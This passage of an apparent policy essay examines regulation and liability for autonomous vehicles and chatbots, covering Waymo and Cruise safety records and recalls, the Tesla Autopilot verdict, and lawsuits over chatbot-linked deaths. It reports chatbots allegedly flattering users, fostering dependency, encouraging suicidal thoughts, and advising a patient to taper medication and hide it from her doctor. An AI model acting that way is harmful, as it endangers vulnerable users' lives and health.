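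With only 64 crashes, luck could affect the estimate. If crashes happen independently of each other, a standard calculation puts the true reduction between about 60% and 76%, so luck alone is very unlikely to explain the result. That range does not allow for mistakes in deciding which crashes to count.

Waymo's researchers reached a similar conclusion in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and split crashes into eleven types. The largest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of crashes with a reported injury was 96% below the human benchmark (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). Waymo has an interest in that result. The IIHS study is better evidence because insurers paid for it, although it still depends on Waymo's mileage figures.

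Both comparisons leave out important conditions. Waymo ran no driverless cars on freeways during the IIHS study, and freeways account for 22% of the crashes that human drivers report to the police (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Robotaxis also often drive empty, so fewer people are in them to be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint that covers every company in the federal files, found that 28% of the more serious driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of similar human crashes. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%. By this estimate, empty cars explained about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

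Jang compared types of crash instead of crash rates, so the analysis could include companies that do not publish their mileage. In serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle, while for human drivers the two are equally common. This makes it less likely that the driverless cars were causing crashes that only look like other people's fault, though abrupt braking by the driverless cars could produce the same pattern.

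The preprint also shows how much the federal system relies on the companies' own accounts. Jang used a language model to judge from the written descriptions whether each crash was serious enough to report to the police. The model's judgment was no for 240 of the 512 crashes in which a police agency was listed elsewhere on the form. In 237 of those 240, the company's description did not mention the police.

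### When a recall does not fix the problem

Waymo owns its cars and can change their software remotely, so its recalls can be very fast. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi slowed for a flooded road with a 40 mph limit but drove into the water. The same day, Waymo restricted its cars' operation in bad weather, and four days later it began a recall of 3,791 vehicles, as Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports. Regulators estimated that all the recalled vehicles had the defect, since they ran the same software.

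A fast software update is less useful if it does not work. In late 2025 the Austin school district listed 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, once while a student was still in the road. Waymo updated the software in November and filed a recall, but the district counted at least five more violations after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. A year later NHTSA was still asking whether the remedy had failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

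Waymo had similar trouble on freeways. It stopped freeway trips in May 2026 and recalled 3,871 cars in June because they could drive into closed construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* reports at least 13 such incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. Waymo later returned to the freeways. According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, three of its taxis entered a construction zone south of San Francisco on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

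On 11 November the California DMV banned Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the new incidents occurred despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrections after May. The ban lasts until the company can show it has fixed the problem. Waymo also stopped freeway service in other states. On 19 November it filed another recall for closed freeway lanes, but did not yet have a remedy.

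According to Waymo, the California freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so there was nobody to claim compensation. The permit system still let the DMV act, even though Waymo's overall record was good. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as it put more cars on the road. The average crash rate can be low even if the software handles a rare situation badly every time. By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, more than five times the distance in the IIHS study, so much of its driving is newer than the best independent evidence.

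### How Cruise lost its permit

Cruise, owned by General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver there hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It judged the cars unsafe for public use and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. The DMV said Cruise had at first shown officials video of the collision but not of the dragging. Cruise disputed that, but in 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

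The DMV acted about three weeks after the crash, which is fast for product law. But it depended on the company for the most important evidence. If the DMV had never seen the rest of the video, it would have known only about a collision that a human driver started, and would have had much less reason to act.

### The verdict against Tesla

Autopilot raises a different problem because a human driver is always partly in charge. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph with Autopilot on. According to CBT News, he had bent down to pick up his phone when the car went through an intersection and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly hurt Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

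In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It also found the car's design defective and its warnings inadequate. Tesla's share of the compensation was more than $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) interprets the verdict as a warning that Tesla cannot count on juries to blame only the driver. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), which said Tesla was likely to appeal.

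The verdict shows that a driver's serious mistake does not always clear the manufacturer. This matters for any AI product whose maker tells people to supervise it, since IIHS notes that watching an automated system is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much. But the verdict does not set a standard for how Autopilot should work. Other juries can decide differently, and Fortune (2023) reported that Tesla had won the first trial over a claim that Autopilot caused a death. The verdict also came more than six years after the Key Largo crash, and Tesla kept selling cars with Autopilot in the meantime, whereas the DMV restricted Waymo within a week.

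### Did safer companies win because of regulation?

Narayanan and Kapoor think self-driving cars show that safety helps companies succeed. They compare Waymo, which they describe as cautious and the leader on safety, with Cruise, Tesla and Uber, which they consider less careful. Cruise closed, Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and Tesla faces lawsuits and investigations. They attribute Waymo's greater success to its better safety. They give regulation a "small but helpful" role, mainly through the threat of losing a licence.

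Four companies are too few to establish this, particularly when they differ in so many other ways. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and has had a very rich parent ever since. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, but the pandemic had also badly damaged its main business that year. General Motors said it withdrew from robotaxis because of the time and money they would need and growing competition. Success may also make caution easier, because a company with plenty of money can wait.

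The safety ranking is difficult to check. The IIHS counted 50 crashes for Cruise and 89 for Waymo, but without Cruise's mileage, nobody can calculate a comparable crash rate. Tesla is also an awkward case. It is still in business and has launched its own robotaxi, the Cybercab, in Austin. The Los Angeles Times reports that NHTSA began investigating it one day later.

Cruise is the best evidence for a causal link, because its driverless service stopped when it lost its permits, while its rival kept operating. The case is stronger evidence that a regulator can take a company off the road than that customers or investors reward safety on their own. This suggests that regulation did more than Narayanan and Kapoor give it credit for, at least in California.

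### What made these fields workable

In both fields, regulators have mostly dealt with products that have a narrow task, such as looking for bleeding on a scan or carrying passengers along mapped streets. This lets a regulator limit one use without banning the whole product, as the DMV did when it took Waymo off the freeways and left it on ordinary roads. Similarly, the FDA authorises software for one condition and requires a new submission for another.

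Human performance also provides a standard for judging these products, since radiologists already read scans and millions of people drive on the same streets as Waymo. The comparison works better for a fleet than for a single accident. In January 2026, a Waymo taxi in Santa Monica braked from 17 mph to under 6 before hitting a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car. Waymo said an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder, as Motor1 reports, but the investigation was still open in November.

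Injuries from cars are much easier to count than medical harm, because a crash has a time, a place and usually a damaged vehicle. When Epic's tool missed a case of sepsis, the patient was already ill, and doctors often treated the infection in time without an alert. If the patient died, the death did not look like a software fault. It took a study of nearly 28,000 patients to reveal the problem.

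Finally, oversight requires someone who can stop the product. California could stop Cruise and Waymo because both needed its permission to operate. Epic's tool needed no permission, and hospitals decided for themselves whether to keep using it. So even in medicine, sector oversight works only for products that the regulator has classified as within its jurisdiction, and that classification can depend on how the maker describes the product.

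## Suing over a defective chatbot

People who believe that a chatbot hurt them or a relative can sue without waiting for a regulator to decide what kind of product it is. But judges must decide early in the case whether the chatbot is a product at all, because strict liability applies only to products. The claimant must then show that the design was defective and that the defect caused the harm. In the United States, the company can also argue that the claim violates free-speech rights, or that Section 230, a federal law protecting internet companies, blocks it. The best-known chatbot cases have either settled or not yet reached trial, so most of the evidence about how these claims fare comes from early rulings and from a verdict against social media companies.

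### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, and was rated for ages 12 and over. He became attached to a chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. It told him it loved him and asked him to stay faithful. He became withdrawn, left a school basketball team and started seeing a therapist, who did not know about the app. In February 2024 he killed himself moments after his last exchange with the chatbot.

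This account comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The court took the allegations of Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, as true, as judges do when deciding whether a case can go ahead, before either side has proved anything. Garcia had sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. The defendants argued that product liability did not apply because Character.AI was a service.

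Judge Anne Conway had little guidance on what counts as a product. Florida's strict liability rule lists a car, a water heater and a chair as examples but doesn't define the term. Courts don't normally treat ideas or words as products, and they disagree about social media. Conway looked at cases about apps. In one, a person hit by a Lyft driver sued Lyft, claiming that its app had distracted the driver. A Florida court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not the ideas it contained.

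Garcia objected to what the characters wrote about sex and suicide. She also objected to the design, saying that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report a problem or block indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Conway ruled that Character.AI was a product as far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She added that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

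This distinction works well for some of Garcia's complaints. A court can decide, without reading any conversations, whether an app should check users' ages. But a character's stutter, or its claim to be a real person, exists only in the words the chatbot writes. If a court counts those as design, it could count almost anything a chatbot writes as design.

Conway let the wrongful death, negligence and product liability claims proceed but dismissed a claim that the companies had intentionally caused emotional distress (MLex, *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide*, 2025). Google had supplied computing services and, according to Garcia, had first developed the underlying model. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) notes that the claims against Google show how liability can extend beyond the company whose name is on the app. This supports Sharkey's view that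 courts can treat a model as a component, although the allegations were never tested at trial.

The ruling is not a strong precedent. Other courts do not have to follow it, and in July 2025 Conway refused to let the defendants appeal it early. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* explains that the parties settled in January 2026, before the court reached the merits. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that early wins like this one may give claimants "false hope". Still, Garcia got past the point at which the readers of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* lost.

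### The ChatGPT cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT made him emotionally dependent on it and gave him information about how to kill himself. Their claims include strict liability and negligence for both defective design and failure to warn, according to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*.

In February 2026 a San Francisco Superior Court judge grouped the Raines' case with eleven others under the name JCCP 5431 (*Order Re*, 2026). The original request to group the cases covered eight of them, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of those eight are about the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The lawyers who made the request blame features such as ChatGPT's memory of personal details, its humanlike manner and its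 sycophancy, or tendency to agree with users and flatter them.

Grouping the cases, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed, should avoid repeated work and conflicting rulings, but it has delayed the cases. The February order paused all twelve, including any arguments over whether the complaints were legally sound. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the claimants' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By early December, nobody had reported a ruling from the court on whether ChatGPT is a product.

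OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If a court accepts that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, the strict liability claims would probably fail, but a company that provides a service can still be negligent. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) therefore goes too far in predicting that this argument will decide the litigation if a court accepts it.

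Some claimants call ChatGPT a service. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI after someone had used ChatGPT to conduct a lawsuit without a lawyer. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* says the case treats OpenAI as a provider of professional services, which is similar to the malpractice approach that Choi favours. OpenAI denies that it has a professional's duties. Field's *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (2026) reports that, in suits over a mass shooting in Canada, the company told a federal court in November that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about violent threats. OpenAI can consistently deny both that ChatGPT is a product and that it owes professional duties, since many services carry no such duties. But if it wins on both points, injured people will mostly have to rely on ordinary negligence.

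State governments are also suing OpenAI. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, on theories that a Mondaq article describes as product liability and failure to warn. Eight more states filed their own suits on 14 October. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They also object to its collection of children's data, and Iowa has a separate claim about the testing of AI agents.

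A state that sues over misleading safety claims usually doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT is a product or that it caused a particular death. This makes its case easier than the Raines', but a win may bring penalties and new rules for the company without compensating any family. Nine state courts will also consider many of the same claims and may reach different answers.

### Was the design defective?

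American courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used in an intended or foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, which courts usually judge by comparing it with a safer alternative.

California lets claimants use either test, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). If they choose risk-utility and show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states require the claimant to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. Florida's supreme court declined to impose that requirement in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015).

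The Raines argue that ChatGPT failed the consumer-expectation test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Jurors may not need an engineer's testimony to conclude that a homework helper should not encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited this test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. ChatGPT launched only in November 2022, and people use it as anything from a search engine to a close friend. A judge could decide that users have no settled expectation of its safety and tell the jury to apply the risk-utility test instead.

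A lawsuit filed in October 2026 shows how a claimant might identify an alternative design. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February after tapering off her medication. Her parents allege that ChatGPT drew up the tapering schedule. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that OpenAI's published rules for its models prohibit reproducing copyrighted text, whatever the user asks. The rule against regulated medical advice has lower priority. The Wans argue that OpenAI knew how to write a firm rule and should have written one for medication.

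This is good evidence that a stricter rule was possible, but not that it would have worked reliably or done more good than harm. A ban on all discussion of doses would also stop patients from checking whether they had misread a label.

Suppose a chatbot causes ten serious injuries a year, and its maker could add a safeguard that ends conversations when it detects a risk of self-harm. The figures in this example are invented.

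| Effect of the safeguard | Amount per year | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries prevented | 4, at $5 million each | $20 million gained |
| Building and running it | | $3 million spent |
| Harmless conversations stopped | 2 million, at $2 each | $4 million lost |

If a safeguard costs $7 million and prevents $20 million of harm, a design without it looks defective. But if it also stopped 10 million harmless conversations, their lost value would bring the total cost to $23 million, and leaving the safeguard out would look reasonable. The people who lose those conversations might include a novelist, a nursing student or someone with no other source of support. Juries rarely use actual figures, but they have to make the same comparison.

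The number of injuries prevented is hard to estimate because a chatbot's replies vary. An engineer can compare two car parts by putting each through the same crash, but a chatbot may answer the same message differently each time. Suppose testers replay one dangerous conversation 1,000 times with each design, and the original gives 20 harmful replies while the safer one gives 12. That is a 40% reduction, which matches the four injuries out of ten in the example. But even if the designs were equally safe, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in six. With 10,000 replays and the same rates, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation, but the testers would still have examined only one of the millions of different conversations that users have.

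Developers also cannot fully explain why a model chooses particular words. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that this makes generative AI fundamentally different from ordinary software. The article suggests that generative AI may not suit the usual alternative-design analysis. But the Raines, for example, don't have to explain how the model chose each sentence if they can show that a rule for ending certain conversations would have saved their son. The lack of an explanation matters more for claims about sycophancy, because retraining a model to be less agreeable may change its other answers in ways that are hard to predict.

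The Wans could also compare GPT-4o, the model Wan had used, with newer models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the day after the estimated date of her death, and it says newer models are better at recognising urgent situations. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's supreme court allowed claimants in strict liability cases to use a manufacturer's later improvements as evidence. The Wans would still have to show that OpenAI could have made those improvements in time.

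### Did the chatbot cause the harm?

In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI blames Adam's death at least partly on his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". The argument about Adam's own choice is much stronger than the one about unforeseeable use, which is weak because OpenAI's own figures show that many people in distress use ChatGPT.

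Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own decision, which breaks the link between an earlier wrong and the death. California recognised an exception in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). A careless defendant can be responsible for the death if the carelessness caused a mental condition in which the person could not control the impulse to die. A family may therefore have to show that a chatbot caused or worsened the person's condition, not just that it gave harmful information. This helps explain why the lawsuits emphasise dependency and delusion so heavily.

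According to the Volokh Conspiracy, four of the ChatGPT cases also accuse OpenAI of breaking a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Breaking a safety law can count as negligence. But this law requires deliberate conduct, which is a problem for the plaintiffs when no employee chose what the chatbot wrote or knew about the conversation.

The two sides will also argue about other possible causes of the harm. Sewell's therapist diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder after he had used Character.AI for months, so his condition may have caused his heavy use, resulted from it, or both. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that he had already struggled with alcohol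 and been through a divorce.

The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who killed himself in April 2026, say police found no history of mental illness or family conflict, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If this is true, it would rule out some obvious alternative explanations for his death. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* describes a similar dispute in California, where lawyers argued in September over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the homes of teenagers suing social media companies.

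Wan's parents can point to a physical cause. The medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy and found only a low level of her medicine in her body. But people who take their medicine can also die this way, and IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* notes that the medical findings do not establish that ChatGPT was responsible. Wan had asked about lowering her dose, and ChatGPT at first recommended medical supervision. If it later told her to hide the plan from her doctor, as her parents allege, her decision is harder to treat as independent of its advice.

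A court can hold both the user and the company responsible. The jury in the Autopilot case found both the driver and Tesla responsible, and California also allows juries to divide responsibility in strict liability cases. A jury could therefore reduce a family's compensation because of the user's choices without rejecting the claim.

Causation is usually harder to prove when the user hurt someone else. In April 2026 a federal judge let Soelberg's estate continue its own lawsuit alongside one over his mother's death, reasoning that whether ChatGPT led Soelberg to kill himself is not necessarily the same question as whether it led him to kill her. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that OpenAI is asking a Florida court to dismiss claims over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. In those cases the shooter's decision came between ChatGPT's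 answers and the victims' injuries.

Saved conversations give many of these families better evidence than the man with bromism had, but the conversations cannot show what would have happened if the chatbot had written something else. To decide that, a jury would need evidence from doctors, relatives and researchers who study how chatbots affect users.

Product-liability claims can also fail when the harm is purely psychological. In *De Leon v. DraftKings*, a federal court in New York dismissed claims about addiction to online gambling because it read New York law as requiring a physical injury for product liability. Someone who became dependent on a chatbot but suffered no physical injury could lose for the same reason.

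### The social media verdict

A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable in March 2026 for harm to a young user and awarded millions of dollars. The companies asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, but the judge refused on 9 June. A New Mexico verdict in March 2026 also went against a social media company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026).

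 The judge found "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design features had harmed the claimant regardless of the content on the platform.

Narayanan and Kapoor call harm from social media extremely hard to attribute, yet jurors in a case against Meta attributed one person's harm to the way an app worked. Their verdict does not settle the scientific question of causation, since a jury needs only to find a cause more likely than not in the case before it. An appeals court may also overturn the verdict, as Meta expects. In November a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims that four school districts had brought against social media companies, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

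### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 generally prevents courts from treating an internet company as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie on Facebook, the person it harms can sue the user but usually not Meta. In the March case, the judge told jurors several times not to base liability on activities that Section 230 protects, but they could still consider the platforms' design.

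Chatbot companies will find Section 230 harder to use, because the model writes the answer itself. A company could argue that the answer derives from training data other people wrote, but Mondaq's article finds this unconvincing when a model produces new text instead of repeating a particular source. Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that Section 230 might not cover AI output. Section 230 has not been a central defence in the chatbot injury cases so far.

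The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbots wrote. Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' rights, but said she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but Conway said it had to explain how they were similar, and in particular how a chatbot's words express an idea.

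She also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked in an earlier case whether a person makes an expressive choice when a website uses a language model to determine what to remove. That question is a reasonable basis for doubting the company's rights, but a weaker one for doubting the users', because people read chatbots' answers for information and ideas whether or not anyone intended to express them.

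Claimants answer that they are suing over design, not speech. The judge in the social media case accepted this argument. The judge could separate a feature of Instagram from the posts because Meta built the feature and other people wrote the posts. With a chatbot, the same company is responsible for both the features and the text that users read.

 This makes Section 230 a weaker defence for chatbot companies than for Meta, but it also makes design harder to separate from speech.

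In the Habib case, the family alleges that ChatGPT led Mathias from the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius to Nietzsche and nihilism. Awarding damages for that would come close to punishing a company for discussing ideas. But the family also alleges that ChatGPT did not alert anyone after he asked about ending his life, and that it helped him schedule a post to appear after his death. A court could require a response to a child in danger without deciding which philosophers a chatbot may discuss.

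### The new European directive

The EU's new product liability directive (2024/2853) counts software as a product but excludes information, so European courts may still have to distinguish a chatbot from its answers. In *Krone* (2021), a case under the old rules, a reader had a toxic reaction after following a newspaper column that said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot company could compare a wrong answer to the column. The claimant could reply that the chatbot's software generated the answer, whereas the newspaper only carried the advice.

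Only people can claim, not companies, although heirs and insurers can take over a person's claim. The directive covers these kinds of harm:

- death and physical injury
- medically recognised harm to psychological health
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work
- loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work

Someone who needed treatment for delusions after using a chatbot could therefore claim without a physical injury, unlike the gamblers in *De Leon*.

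A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and any ability to keep learning after release. The claimant doesn't have to propose an alternative design, but could not win just by showing that a newer model is safer, because a better version does not by itself make an older one defective.

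The directive also lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, if the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible. If the company fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

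Parents in the Raines' position could use their son's conversations to make their claim plausible and then ask for OpenAI's safety tests. This could be a major change in countries where claimants have had little access to company documents. American claimants can already demand such documents, and *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* predicts that they will be the main point of dispute in the ChatGPT cases.

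The parents would get less help with causation. A court presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, but most suicides have nothing to do with a chatbot. Another presumption, for cases where the link is excessively difficult to prove for technical or scientific reasons, might help if the parents can show that a link is likely. The company could answer that the difficulty comes from the complexity of a person's life, not from its software.

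In most countries, companies can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Courts can reduce compensation if the injured person was also at fault. But a company cannot use the defence that a defect appeared only after release if an update under its control caused it, which is important for software that changes every few weeks.

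A chatbot released on or before 9 December 2026 stays under the 1985 rules unless a later change is substantial enough to make it a new product, so lawyers are likely to argue about which updates qualify. EU countries must put the directive into national law by the same date. Germany's cabinet approved a bill to do this in December 2025. If a country is late, an injured person cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

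### Proposed laws for AI liability

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people who had to prove fault, including those suing a deployer instead of a manufacturer. For example, a job applicant who suspected that an employer's AI system had discriminated against them could have asked a court to order disclosure of evidence about the system. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Such claims now depend on other EU rules and on national laws, which vary.

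In the United States, Hawley and Durbin's AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products for claims under federal law. AI Standard of Care's *AI Product Liability* describes it as the first federal bill to do so explicitly. The senators introduced it in September 2025, and it has not become law. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, the senators will have to reintroduce it. Even if it passes, families will have to prove that a chatbot was defective and caused the harm, and companies can still invoke the First Amendment, which Congress cannot override with an ordinary law.

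## Systems with no fixed purpose

Unlike a court, which already knows what the user asked when it hears a chatbot case, a regulator writing rules in advance has to know what the product is for. There is no short answer for a general chatbot. Critics of the normal-technology view think product-safety regulation fits AI worst on this point.

### Why intended purpose matters

A product's intended purpose determines who regulates it, which tests it must pass and how much risk is acceptable. A steel blade for cooking is an ordinary consumer good, but one for surgery is a medical device, so a different authority regulates it and the maker has to show that it is sterile. Regulators may approve a cancer drug that can make patients seriously ill, since the disease is worse, but none would accept those side effects in a cold remedy.

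The maker largely decides a product's purpose, since it writes the label, the manual and the advertisements. This works for most goods because their shape limits what people do with them; people rarely use a toaster for anything except toasting bread. But a chatbot will attempt almost any task that someone can describe in words, so its maker can call it a writing assistant while millions of people ask it about their medicines.

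### One chatbot, three uses

Suppose a woman uses the same chatbot in one day to get a recipe, find the right dose of a painkiller for her son, and rank 40 job applicants at work.

Hardly any specific rules apply to a recipe written by a chatbot. Food law covers people who sell food, not people who write recipes. The EU AI Act generally requires the chatbot's maker to tell users they are dealing with an AI system, and AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, notes that the EU's recent postponements do not affect this duty. If the recipe makes the user ill, her main remedy is to sue. She chose to use the chatbot for cooking, and although the developer could have tested it on popular recipes, no rule required it to.

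The rules for the dose depend on who supplied the software and for what purpose. A program that a company sells for calculating children's doses is a medical device. In the EU an independent body would normally have to check it before sale, and in the United States the FDA would decide what evidence the maker needs. A general chatbot whose maker disclaims medical use may escape both checks, even if it gives an identical answer. The mother chose this use too, and she is badly placed to check the answer because she lacks the knowledge to work out the dose herself. The developer could compare the chatbot's answers with a pharmacist's reference book, at least for common drugs.

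Ranking job applicants is subject to the most rules. Discrimination law applies to an employer whatever tool it uses, and New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The EU AI Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, but the resulting duties do not apply until December 2027. Mondaq reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, so having a manager review the ranking would not change the classification.

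The employer chose this use and can test it. Suppose it runs 1,000 old applications through the chatbot, half from men and half from women, and the chatbot shortlists 100 men and 70 women. The women's selection rate is 14% and the men's is 20%, a ratio of 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The employer can find this problem without knowing how the model works, but it can't retrain the model to fix it.

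People also move between these categories without noticing. The man with bromism wanted a substitute for table salt, a matter of both cooking and health. A developer could train its chatbot to treat such questions more carefully, but a regulator that divides its rules by use still has to decide which rules cover them.

### The argument from generality

The critics argue that tests cannot cover all of a general model's uses because nobody can list those uses in advance. They also argue that a fault in one model can pass into many products, and that deployers often cannot see or repair it.

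*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why a general model is hard to test by comparing it with a system built for one task. A program that predicts whether borrowers will repay has an obvious test, because the lender knows which past borrowers repaid. Its inputs are always loan applications, and another team can repeat the test on the same data. A language model learns to predict missing or upcoming words, which does not indicate which job it should do well. Testers therefore measure broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that do not resemble what people ask. A company that builds on the model may then change the model's behaviour with extra training or new instructions.

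The number of users adds to the problem. If testers try 3,000 health conversations and find no dangerous answer, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. But at OpenAI's figure of 40 million health users a day, a rate just below that limit could still mean almost 40,000 dangerous answers daily. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones, which is no longer true when people find a new use. Developers can sample real conversations after release, so the tests are least representative before release, when most product-safety checks take place.

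Faults can spread because companies build many products on one model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that every system built on a model inherits the capabilities the model acquired in training, and that no single application reveals all of them. If a model tends to give adult doses for children, a pharmacy's assistant, a parenting app and a hospital's note-taking tool could all repeat the error. The pharmacy could guard against this by making its assistant look up every dose in a database, but each company has to know about the weakness before it can add a safeguard.

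Deployers may struggle to find faults in a general-purpose system. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) examines the use of such systems by the police. A force that uses a commercial model over the internet cannot inspect how it works internally. It can ask the model to explain an answer, but experiments have found that such explanations often leave out the factors that produced the answer. Some faults are also hard to count. A model might describe one ethnic group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed", and someone would have to read many reports closely to notice. Even then, the force could only reword its instructions or stop using the tool. If the developer updates the model, the force's earlier findings may no longer hold.

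### Should rules target models or uses?

Wang and colleagues doubt rules aimed at models because models are so general. The same model can produce a children's story, a legal document and computer code, which raise different concerns. Rules for the model itself can't account for those differences, so they have to be based on technical features, such as the amount of computing used in training. These features are easy to measure but are poor guides to danger, since a harmless climate model can need enormous computing power and a small model can be used to flood a website with false claims.

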